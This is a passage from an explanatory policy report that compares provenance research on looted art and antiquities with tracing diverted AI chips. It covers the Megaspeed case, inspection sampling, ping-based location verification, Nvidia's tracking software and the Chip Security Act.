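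The threshold has not stopped museums from buying looted objects. In *Beyond “Due Diligence”*, Boxer describes the archives of the dealers Giacomo Medici and Gianfranco Becchina, which contained photographs of looted antiquities with soil still on them. Major museums had relied on false records when they bought such pieces. Boxer considers enforcement of the convention uneven and the trade still largely self-regulated.

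Gaps are also common in the antiquities market. The archaeologists Christopher Chippindale and David Gill checked catalogues of classical collections and exhibitions for where each object was found and when it "surfaced", meaning when anyone first recorded it above ground. Most of the objects had no documented findspot. The archaeologist Neil Brodie found similar omissions in auction catalogues. If most antiquities on sale lack a documented origin, a missing origin does little to distinguish a recently looted vase from one that has been in private hands for a century.

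Researchers therefore look for other warning signs alongside the gap. After the war, a US intelligence unit listed people who had dealt in looted art, and a gap in 1941 is much more worrying if one of those names appears next to it. Other warning signs are a scraped-off label and a phrase such as "private Swiss collection" with no name or date. BIS publishes its own warning signs for exporters, including a buyer whose business has no apparent use for the product and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

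The dates that matter for a chip depend on its model and location. For an A100 in China, the main question is whether it arrived before October 2022. For a resale within Singapore or Malaysia, it is whether the sale took place before 19 November 2026. The new licence requirement took effect that day in both countries and in Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

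Much shorter gaps matter for chips. A smuggler can move a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen in a few days, so a two-week gap in the record may be enough to hide an illegal export.

The position of the gap matters too. A museum reading a provenance usually has the painting in front of it and wants to know about an earlier period. An investigator looking for diverted chips often has a record that is good until a certain date and then stops. If a server disappears from the records for a month and an inspector then finds it in its authorised data centre, it probably did not go to China, but if nobody has seen it since the month began, it could be anywhere.

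### Freeports and private sales

Some gaps exist because owners wanted privacy. An auction normally leaves a public catalogue with a date, a description and often a photograph. A private sale may leave only an invoice in a dealer's files, and the buyer's agent may never tell the seller who the buyer is. Decades later, a researcher may find no record of the sale.

Freeports make such sales harder to trace. A freeport is a storage zone where goods can stay without import duty or sales tax until they enter the local market. Governments created them mainly for cargo in transit, but collectors keep art in them for years. If one freeport customer sells a painting to another, the warehouse staff may only have to move it to a different room or change the name on an account. The account may belong to a company holding the painting for someone else. Medici kept antiquities and photographs in the Geneva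 freeport, where police found them in 1995.

Nearly all sales of AI servers are private, and servers can wait in bonded warehouses, where import duty is not yet due. But long storage is more suspicious for a chip than for a painting. A painting may gain value during ten years in a freeport, while an accelerator earns nothing in storage and loses value as newer models come out. A cloud company that keeps $50 million of servers in crates for six months should have an explanation. There may be a good one, such as a delayed power connection at its new data centre, which the power company could confirm.

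### How much a gap proves

How strongly a gap suggests diversion depends on how often lawful chips have one too. Let *d* be the share of resold chips that smugglers have diverted, *g* the share of diverted chips with a gap in their records, and *h* the share of lawful chips with one. Then

P(diverted | gap) = dg / (dg + (1 − d)h)

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose smugglers have diverted 5 per cent of resold chips, and 80 per cent of those have a gap in their records. The table compares two markets of 1,000 resold chips. In the first, 30 per cent of lawful chips have a gap, and in the second only 2 per cent do.

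| | Poorly recorded trade | Well-recorded trade |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips with a gap | 40 | 40 |
| Lawful chips with a gap | 285 | 19 |
| All chips with a gap | 325 | 59 |
| Chance that a chip with a gap is diverted | 12% | 68% |

The smugglers behave the same way in both markets. In the first, BIS would have to investigate about eight chips with gaps to find one diverted chip, and seven honest owners would have to explain themselves. In the second, it would have to investigate about three to find two. A gap is therefore informative only when honest trade is well recorded. The antiquities trade is closer to the first market, and probably worse.

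The result also depends on how common diversion is. If smugglers have diverted only 1 per cent of the chips, a gap in the well-recorded market implies a 29 per cent chance of diversion instead of 68. On a resale route that smugglers favour, where they might have diverted 20 per cent of the chips, the same gap would imply a 91 per cent chance. An investigator with limited time should start with gaps on such routes.

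A second warning sign can partly make up for poor records. Suppose companies less than a year old sold half of the diverted chips and a tenth of the lawful ones. In the poorly recorded market, a chip with both a gap and a new seller would have a 41 per cent chance of being diverted, if new sellers kept records as carefully as established ones. They probably keep worse records, so the two signs would overlap and the chance would be lower.

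Smugglers would also adapt. If BIS began to investigate every gap, more of them would forge the missing entries. Suppose this cut the share of diverted chips with a gap from 80 to 20 per cent. Even in the well-recorded market, a gap would then imply only a 34 per cent chance of diversion. A chip with a complete record would have a 4.1 per cent chance of having been diverted, only slightly below the 5 per cent chance before anyone checked its records.

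### Gaps that better paperwork could close

In the example, moving from 12 to 68 per cent requires companies to eliminate most of the gaps in lawful trade. Many of these gaps would have ordinary causes.

The first chips in any new system would have gaps in their records because their owners bought them before recording began. Owners could register these chips with whatever invoices they still have. This would give each chip a documented starting point, much as the 1970 UNESCO Convention does for antiquities, but it would prove little about the chip's earlier movements. A smuggler could also register chips as being in Malaysia when they were already in China. The problem should shrink fairly quickly because data centres replace their accelerators, whereas museums may still be dealing with undocumented antiquities a century from now.

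Used servers create more gaps. When a cloud company goes bankrupt, the liquidator has to raise money for its creditors, and the quickest way may be to sell everything in the building as one lot. The system administrators who knew the passwords may have left, so nobody can read the identifiers from the running machines. The buyer then resells the servers to several dealers with an invoice for "assorted data-centre equipment". A court or creditor could prevent almost all of this by requiring the liquidator to scan every chassis and module before the sale, and honest liquidators have little reason to refuse. Scanning would be a greater burden for small dealers, especially if they had to open each server to see the modules.

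Paperwork can also mostly account for repairs and the breaking up of servers, if each module has its own entry. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports cases in which people removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. An inspector who later finds an empty slot therefore needs to know whether the module is at a repair depot. A repair ticket with the serial numbers of the old and new modules would show this, and the depot could confirm that the old one arrived.

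Better records of lawful sales by liquidators and repairers would help even if smugglers ignored the rules, because the gaps that remained would be less likely to have an innocent explanation.

### Borders and rented chips

Good paperwork is less useful if an investigator cannot obtain it. A Malaysian reseller may have a complete file and refuse to show it to BIS, which may then need the Malaysian government's help to get it.

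Singapore, for example, has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it acts against companies that break its own laws or behave dishonestly, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Singaporean police can therefore investigate a buyer who lied to a server maker, but a breach of US rules alone may not be grounds for an investigation. Singapore also says it received "limited information or assistance" from the United States after asking in September 2025 for help with its investigation of Megaspeed, according to a Washington Post report cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

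Public records can fill a little of this gap. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records, it found at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million and the purchases $1.7 million, tiny amounts compared with estimates of the whole trade. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low. A purchase record from a Chinese university also shows only the end of the chain. The manufacturer knows the beginning, but the companies in between may be in countries that will not share their records.

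Rented chips create a different problem because the user can change while the owner, holder and location stay the same, leaving no visible gap. An end-user field would help with large, long rentals, which normally have a contract, and the biggest ones to Chinese companies now need a licence anyway. Short rentals are harder to track because a cloud provider may divide one server among several customers and change them every hour, and any customer may resell its share. Listing them all in each chip's history would be impractical and expose a lot of commercial information. It would be more workable to name only customers above a certain size and require the provider to keep billing data for the rest. A Chinese company could still rent through several small intermediaries, and to find it, BIS would have to know who paid them, which the chip's record would not show.

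### Megaspeed and hidden owners

Paperwork also has limits when a company conceals who controls it. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, and the dispute concerns both who owns the company and where its hardware is. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026) reported that investigations were continuing on 5 December 2026 and had not led to charges.

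The company began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, traces its later owners. In the style of a museum provenance, the company's own history would read:

> 7Road Holdings, China; sold to Huang Le Ltd., British Virgin Islands, 2023; sold to Swiftdata, Singapore, 10 November 2023.

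This list has no gap, but it does not show conclusively who controls Megaspeed. Huang Le Ltd. belonged to Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Swiftdata belongs to Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. According to AsiaOne, Swiftdata has existed only since October 2023, and the two companies have the same two listed officers. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale.

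Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that people outside China own and operate it. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Both could be right, since someone can control a company through loans, contracts or a friendly shareholder without appearing on its share register. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, it would have needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia.

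The company's filings do not make clear who was running it either. AsiaOne cites media reports that Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023. But a joint statement with the Commerce Department, published by the Department of Justice (2026), describes her as chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. She may have returned to the job or held a different title in between. An exporter that relied on the 2023 change of directors could have misjudged who was in charge.

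Megaspeed's finances raised further questions. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, about 800 times as much. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show around 136,000 chips. At least some of the money may have a lawful explanation. In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which US rules then allowed. The Business Times reports that Alibaba made a payment under the agreement in June, the month Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing chips. A prepayment by a large customer could help a small company borrow much more. The loan documents would show whether that happened and who backed the loans.

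The location of the chips is disputed as well. Bloomberg found discrepancies between the number imported and the data centres it could identify, but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Epoch AI takes the reporting to suggest that the Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia reportedly failed to find about 50,000 chips in an audit, which would be more than a third of the total. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS officers visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found sealed crates of servers that were supposed to be running. The servers could have been in crates because someone planned to ship them elsewhere or because the data centre was not ready.

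A fourth piece of evidence comes from a 2024 investor presentation in which Megaspeed illustrated its largest data centre with a rendering of a project in Shanghai. On its own, the rendering could be a borrowed picture. But Bloomberg has since reported, citing filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to Huang and Megaspeed installed smuggled Nvidia chips at the site. The Business Times says Nvidia has declined for more than a year to answer questions about it.

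Megaspeed and Nvidia reject the main allegation. In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites or reviewed its business over six months and found no violation, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia, which has called the claims of diversion "debunked", said at the time that all the chips were on site, but its later statement referred only to "substantially" all of them. If that meant 99 per cent, about 1,360 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to fill 170 servers with eight each.

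The US government has not endorsed Megaspeed's account of the inspections. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singaporean officials visited the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on its Entity List, and AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister said his country's investigation would continue.

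The listing is weaker evidence of diversion than it may appear. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not state that any had occurred. BIS listed seven companies, including Swiftdata, and gave 7Road International as an alias so that exporters searching for the old name would also find the entry.

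A good chip record would have resolved some of this dispute. Inspectors could have gone to the address listed for each of the 136,000 chips and compared serial numbers, and Nvidia would not have needed to reconstruct the locations afterwards. The record would have listed Megaspeed or a subsidiary as the owner and Alibaba as a user. It would not have revealed a hidden owner unless someone had investigated the shareholders and lenders.

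Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). If the firm reads every module's identifiers and compares them with Nvidia's sales records, it could find out which chips are missing. It would still need delivery receipts and rental contracts from 2024 to find out where the chips had been. Data-centre operators may hold some of these documents, and Tom's Hardware reports that one operator, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, has removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

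## Checking where the chip is

Even a complete custody record may be wrong about where a chip is today, so investigators also need to examine the hardware. Art researchers similarly check an object's claimed history against physical evidence. Soil in the crevices of a vase can contradict a claim that it spent a century in a drawing room, and fresh saw marks on the back of a stone relief can show that someone recently cut it from a wall. Such evidence can expose a false history but rarely helps to find a missing object, because an expert needs the object in hand to study it. Investigators can check an AI accelerator remotely, however, if it is switched on and can reply to a message over the internet. The time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be.

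### Inspecting a sample

The most direct check is to visit the data centre. CNAS's sampling calculation for all the chips abroad also works for a single site. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector picks *k* of them at random, then

P(at least one missing) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With 10 per cent missing and a sample of 29, this gives

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

How well a sample works depends much more on the size of the loss than on the size of the site. A sample of 29 chips works about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 1,000.

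| Share of listed chips missing | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An operator with 20,000 chips could send 1 per cent of them to China. Those 200 chips would be worth $10 million at $50,000 each, and a sample of 29 would have only a 25 per cent chance of including one of them.

The calculation assumes that every listed chip is equally likely to be in the sample. The inspector therefore has to draw the sample from the list of chips that should be there and ask the operator to produce those chips. Picking 29 servers while walking through the hall would not work, because a missing server could never be picked. If the operator chooses the sample, it can pick 29 chips that are present, and the inspector will find nothing wrong however many others are missing.

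The inspector also has to read each chip's electronic identity. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the suspects put labels on non-working replicas before a BIS officer arrived, so checking more labels would not have helped. If every unit in the warehouse was a replica, trying to start one would have exposed the deception. Avellar recommends that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for tampering on labels and stickers, and check the credentials of everyone who accompanies them against a list submitted in advance. A working server could still be the wrong one, so the inspector should also have the accelerator sign a fresh challenge. Ideally, the inspector would send the challenge over a cable plugged directly into the server, with its other network connections removed, so that the operator cannot relay it to a chip in another country.

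Operators should learn which chips are in the sample only when the inspector arrives. With a week's warning, a company could fly a few missing servers back. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman similarly argues that inspections in general should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

BIS often lacks a suitable list to sample from. Avellar points out that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time but not what it has now, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend these requirements to other data centres.

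BIS has few inspectors abroad. CNAS counted six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. If those six carried out all 460 annual inspections in its sampling plan, each would do about 77 a year, in addition to checks on every other kind of controlled product. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects the agency to remain short of resources even if Congress provides the money.

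BIS also has no system yet for accrediting private auditors to share the work. Video inspections would be cheaper than visits, but Avellar rates them as less effective because an operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification checks a chip without sending anyone to see it. IAPS considered this kind of scheme the most promising approach in 2024. It combines attestation, in which the chip signs a fresh challenge, with a measurement of how long the reply takes:

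1. The verifier chooses a landmark, which is a server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres.
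5. The verifier repeats the test several times, keeps the fastest reply, and does the same from other landmarks. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *s* is the shortest time in which the chip could sign, the maximum distance in kilometres is

d = 150 × (t − s)

Suppose a Malaysian company says its accelerator is in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply in 14 milliseconds. Even if signing took no time, the chip could be no more than 14 × 150 = 2,100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. If the manufacturer knows that signing takes at least 10 milliseconds, at most 4 remain for the journey, and the limit falls to 600 kilometres. The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur,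 about 300 kilometres from Singapore.

Most internet traffic goes through glass fibre, where light travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Using the slower speed would reduce the limit from 600 to 400 kilometres. But a smuggler with a fast radio link could then make a chip seem closer than it is, so the speed of light in a vacuum is the safer assumption.

If the chip were in Shenzhen, the journey through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds and the whole reply at least 36. The formula would then give a limit of 3,900 kilometres, and both Shenzhen and Johor Bahru are within that distance. A congested network in Johor Bahru could cause the same delay. Reply times can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

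A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, which favours the verifier in one respect. Relaying the challenge to a distant chip, which can defeat ordinary attestation, only adds to the delay. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. The check is useful only if the rules make the owner responsible for getting a fast enough reply. BIS could, for instance, give an owner a month to fix a slow connection and then send an inspector.

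A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could defeat the test by putting the key on a computer near the landmark. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security, told Mulligan that the key is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, which a government or a large smuggling network might be able to obtain.

People can fake GPS signals, and real ones often do not get through a data centre's walls. Timing a reply also reveals less about the customer, since the landmark receives the chip's rough location but no information about the data on it.

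*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another way to combine the results. The verifier uses past measurements from each landmark to estimate which location best fits all the delays. This estimate can be more precise than the limit given by drawing circles, but a smuggler could shift it by adding different delays to the replies to different landmarks. The circles are probably more useful for enforcement because extra delay can only make them larger.

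### How well it works in practice

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of whether round-trip times from internet probes with published coordinates could distinguish a rented cloud machine's true location from 11 false ones at data centres around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true location and ruled out 9 of the 11 false ones.

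The remaining two false locations passed the test, so a passing result does not prove an owner's claim. One of the 169 probes that responded gave an impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that result because it was inconsistent with the others, but a verifier who relied on only two or three landmarks might not notice such an error. The test also measured the delay to the rented machine, whereas a check on a smuggler would need to time a signature from the accelerator itself.

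Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a timing difference of only about a fifth of a millisecond. The method would easily distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but could not reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres. A server that moved from Johor Bahru to Singapore might appear not to have moved, even though the shipment would be a reexport. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a rental to a Chinese company.

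A worldwide system could work with a fairly small network of landmarks. Mulligan cites earlier research that found good accuracy with fewer than 500, and the verifier could rent existing servers for them. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres for security. Google's task is easier than a verifier's because it owns the chips and the buildings, and its staff have no reason to deceive it.

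### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers could choose whether to install it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service, also available as an open-source project, that shows customers where their accelerators are, monitors their condition and checks their integrity cryptographically. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

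On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own visits to customers after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

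Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Tom's Hardware reported earlier, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that companies must join the monitoring programme to have official partner status. That condition would give Nvidia some leverage.

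The tool's limited coverage of older chips may be a greater weakness. H100s can sign attestation reports, but Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the attestation used by Fleet Intelligence only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the signed check would not cover the H100s and H200s in many of the known smuggling cases. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a shell company posing as an ordinary business could avoid it. A neocloud that sent its servers to China could stop running the software, although Nvidia would then know which chips were missing and could ask about them.

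### Trackers in shipments

Neither software nor ping tests can locate a server in a crate. Avellar notes that ping tests provide little information about a server's location during shipping and warehousing, when smugglers often divert servers.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with knowledge of the practice, that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. People in the supply chain described devices hidden in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

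A tracker can record the part of a shipment's journey that false paperwork leaves out. It doesn't depend on the buyer's cooperation, and it works while the accelerators are off. But it shows only its own location, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a Malaysian warehouse and send the server on without it. Reuters reported that some resellers looked for trackers and removed them. Trackers also have to be placed before the shipment leaves, so they are much better suited to monitoring a company already under investigation than to finding an unknown smuggler.

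### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight introduced a House version six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The bill has changed since then. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using methods feasible at the time.

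A mechanism need not be built into the chip. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists four possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certification by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure and continuous control of them
- ping-based location verification using a trusted landmark
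- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves.

Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the method. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill and expects chipmakers to select a suitable one. Rehman reads the committee's version as leaving the decision to the Commerce Department. If Commerce accepted predictable audits, companies could satisfy the law with inspections that a smuggler had time to prepare for.

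The reporting requirement is potentially stronger. Within a year, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, with reasonable time for repairs. The requirement would therefore apply to a chip that stopped responding, even if BIS could not prove that it was in China. Reports would also have to cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location.

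Another provision would allow the department to set up a register of all exported advanced chips, listing where each one is and who uses it. The committee's version makes the register optional, but Rehman argues it should be mandatory.

The committee's version also extends the original bill's deadlines for Commerce to introduce the basic requirement and the reporting rule, from 180 days to a year each. Commerce would have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and up to two more to require them if it chose to, so Rehman calculates that stronger protections might take about four years. The requirement appears to apply when a chip is shipped or transferred, so chips already installed abroad might not need a mechanism until somebody moved or sold them.

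### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, though some accounts wrongly say that Congress did. Its supporters are now trying to include it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

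In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to include all three in the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a common text.

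Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip bills in the defense bill. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it.

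The chip measure now looks likely to be included in the defence bill, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the negotiators could still change the wording before they publish it. Faisal also notes that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to get another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

### The dispute over feasibility, security and cost

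The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more optimistic in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm it. Foster's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports it. Petrie, who has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, also thought adding the necessary communication would take only a firmware update and little work.

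Part of the disagreement may be about what "feasible" means. Nvidia can probably locate chips whose owners keep them connected and run its software. It is less clear whether Nvidia can locate chips whose owners try to deceive it, and neither Foster's account nor the test on a cloud machine shows whether it can. The bill does not require a system that nobody can defeat, and CSET's comparison of methods suggests that no single method has to be perfect. CSET found ping tests more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended combining them with a few visits.

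Critics also object to location checks on security grounds, comparing them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given authorities access to encrypted communications. Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia denies that its chips have any, and software experts told them that the company could add location checks without weakening the chips' security.

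*The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars reading the law as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This answers the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to install them, but the quoted words do not stop Nvidia from doing so voluntarily.

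Foreign buyers may also worry about stricter controls later. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to propose a stricter law under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would give the US government much more control than a location check would. Buyers who expected such a law might hesitate to buy chips with any tracking system, even one that was limited at first.

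The industry association also told NBC News that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips. Supporters think the opposite could happen, because Washington might approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia if it could check where the chips went. One prominent supporter of the bill, the company GeoComply, sells location-checking technology and could benefit from the legislation.

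The software itself may cost little, since Fleet Intelligence is free, but honest customers could still lose time to extra checks and delayed approvals. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that properly vetted customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rules. He was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help those customers get their chips.

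## Reconstructing a chain after diversion

BIS can learn from a failed location check that a chip is missing, but not who took it or how it travelled. Provenance researchers have the same problem when a looted object turns up in a museum or at auction. They work backwards from where the object is now until they reach someone who had a right to it.

### Working backwards from an object

The researcher begins by dating the last secure record, meaning the latest reliable evidence that places the object with a known owner or holder. The researcher then lists everyone who could have had the object since, such as dealers in the same city, an agency that confiscated property there, or the shipper who emptied the owner's flat. Some of these people will have left papers. A dealer's stock book, in which the firm numbered its purchases and sales, may give a date and a price. Shipping papers give addresses,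 and an old photograph may show the object on somebody's wall. Finally, the researcher looks for an independent second source for each link, because dealers in looted art sometimes falsified their own books.

A portrait of a young woman by Thomas Couture was found in the collection of Cornelius Gurlitt, whose father Hildebrand had dealt in art for the Nazi regime. Researchers suspected that it had belonged to Georges Mandel, a Jewish French politician whose Paris home the Germans looted. After the war, Mandel's partner had reported a missing portrait with a small hole in the canvas at the height of the sitter's chest. Gurlitt's picture had a repaired hole in that spot, and Germany returned it to Mandel's family in January 2019.

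The family only had to show who had lost the portrait and that this was the same picture. They did not need to know everyone who had handled it between Mandel and Gurlitt. A diversion case depends much more on the middle of the chain, where the unlawful sale or shipment took place.

### Photographs from a smuggler's files

Investigators can also use a trafficker's own records to look for the objects. When Swiss and Italian police searched the dealer Giacomo Medici's Geneva storerooms in September 1995, they found about 3,800 objects and fragments, more than 4,000 photographs of pieces he had handled, and about 35,000 sheets of paper. A Rome court convicted him in 2004 and sentenced him to ten years, which an appeal court later cut to eight.

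The photographs were useful because they recorded objects that Medici had already sold. Many showed vases before a restorer had cleaned and mended them. Some were Polaroids of a type first sold in 1972, so an object that looked freshly dug in one had probably come out of the ground after the 1970 UNESCO convention. Italian investigators compared the pictures with museum catalogues. The evidence helped persuade the Metropolitan Museum in 2006 to return 21 objects to Italy, and the J. Paul Getty Museum in 2007 to return 40.

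The Greek archaeologist Christos Tsirogiannis has continued this work for nearly two decades, comparing Medici's photographs and those of other dealers with objects in museums and auction catalogues. According to press reports, he has made more than 1,500 identifications. One was a Greek vase from southern Italy, attributed to the painter Python, which the Metropolitan had bought at Sotheby's in 1989 for $90,000. Tsirogiannis matched it to Medici's Polaroids and published the match in 2014. The Manhattan District Attorney's office seized the vase in July 2017.

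A match proves that a convicted trafficker handled an object, but seldom shows which tomb it came from or who dug it up. Auction houses complain that they cannot check their lots against the photographs because the authorities have not published the full archives. Their complaint is reasonable, although a dishonest owner could use an open archive to learn which pieces to keep out of sight.

The closest equivalent for chips would be a smuggling broker's list of serial numbers. Tsirogiannis has to recognise a cleaned and mended vase from a blurred picture of its fragments, while Nvidia could compare thousands of serial numbers with its sales records in seconds. One laptop seized from a broker might therefore connect hundreds of accelerators to their first buyers, if the broker had recorded the serial numbers.

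### The Gurlitt collection

Tracing is harder when investigators have only the objects. In 2012, prosecutors from Augsburg seized more than 1,200 works from Cornelius Gurlitt's flat in Munich. Pictures in his Salzburg house brought the collection to about 1,600. The German government appointed a task force to find out which works the Nazis had taken from their owners.

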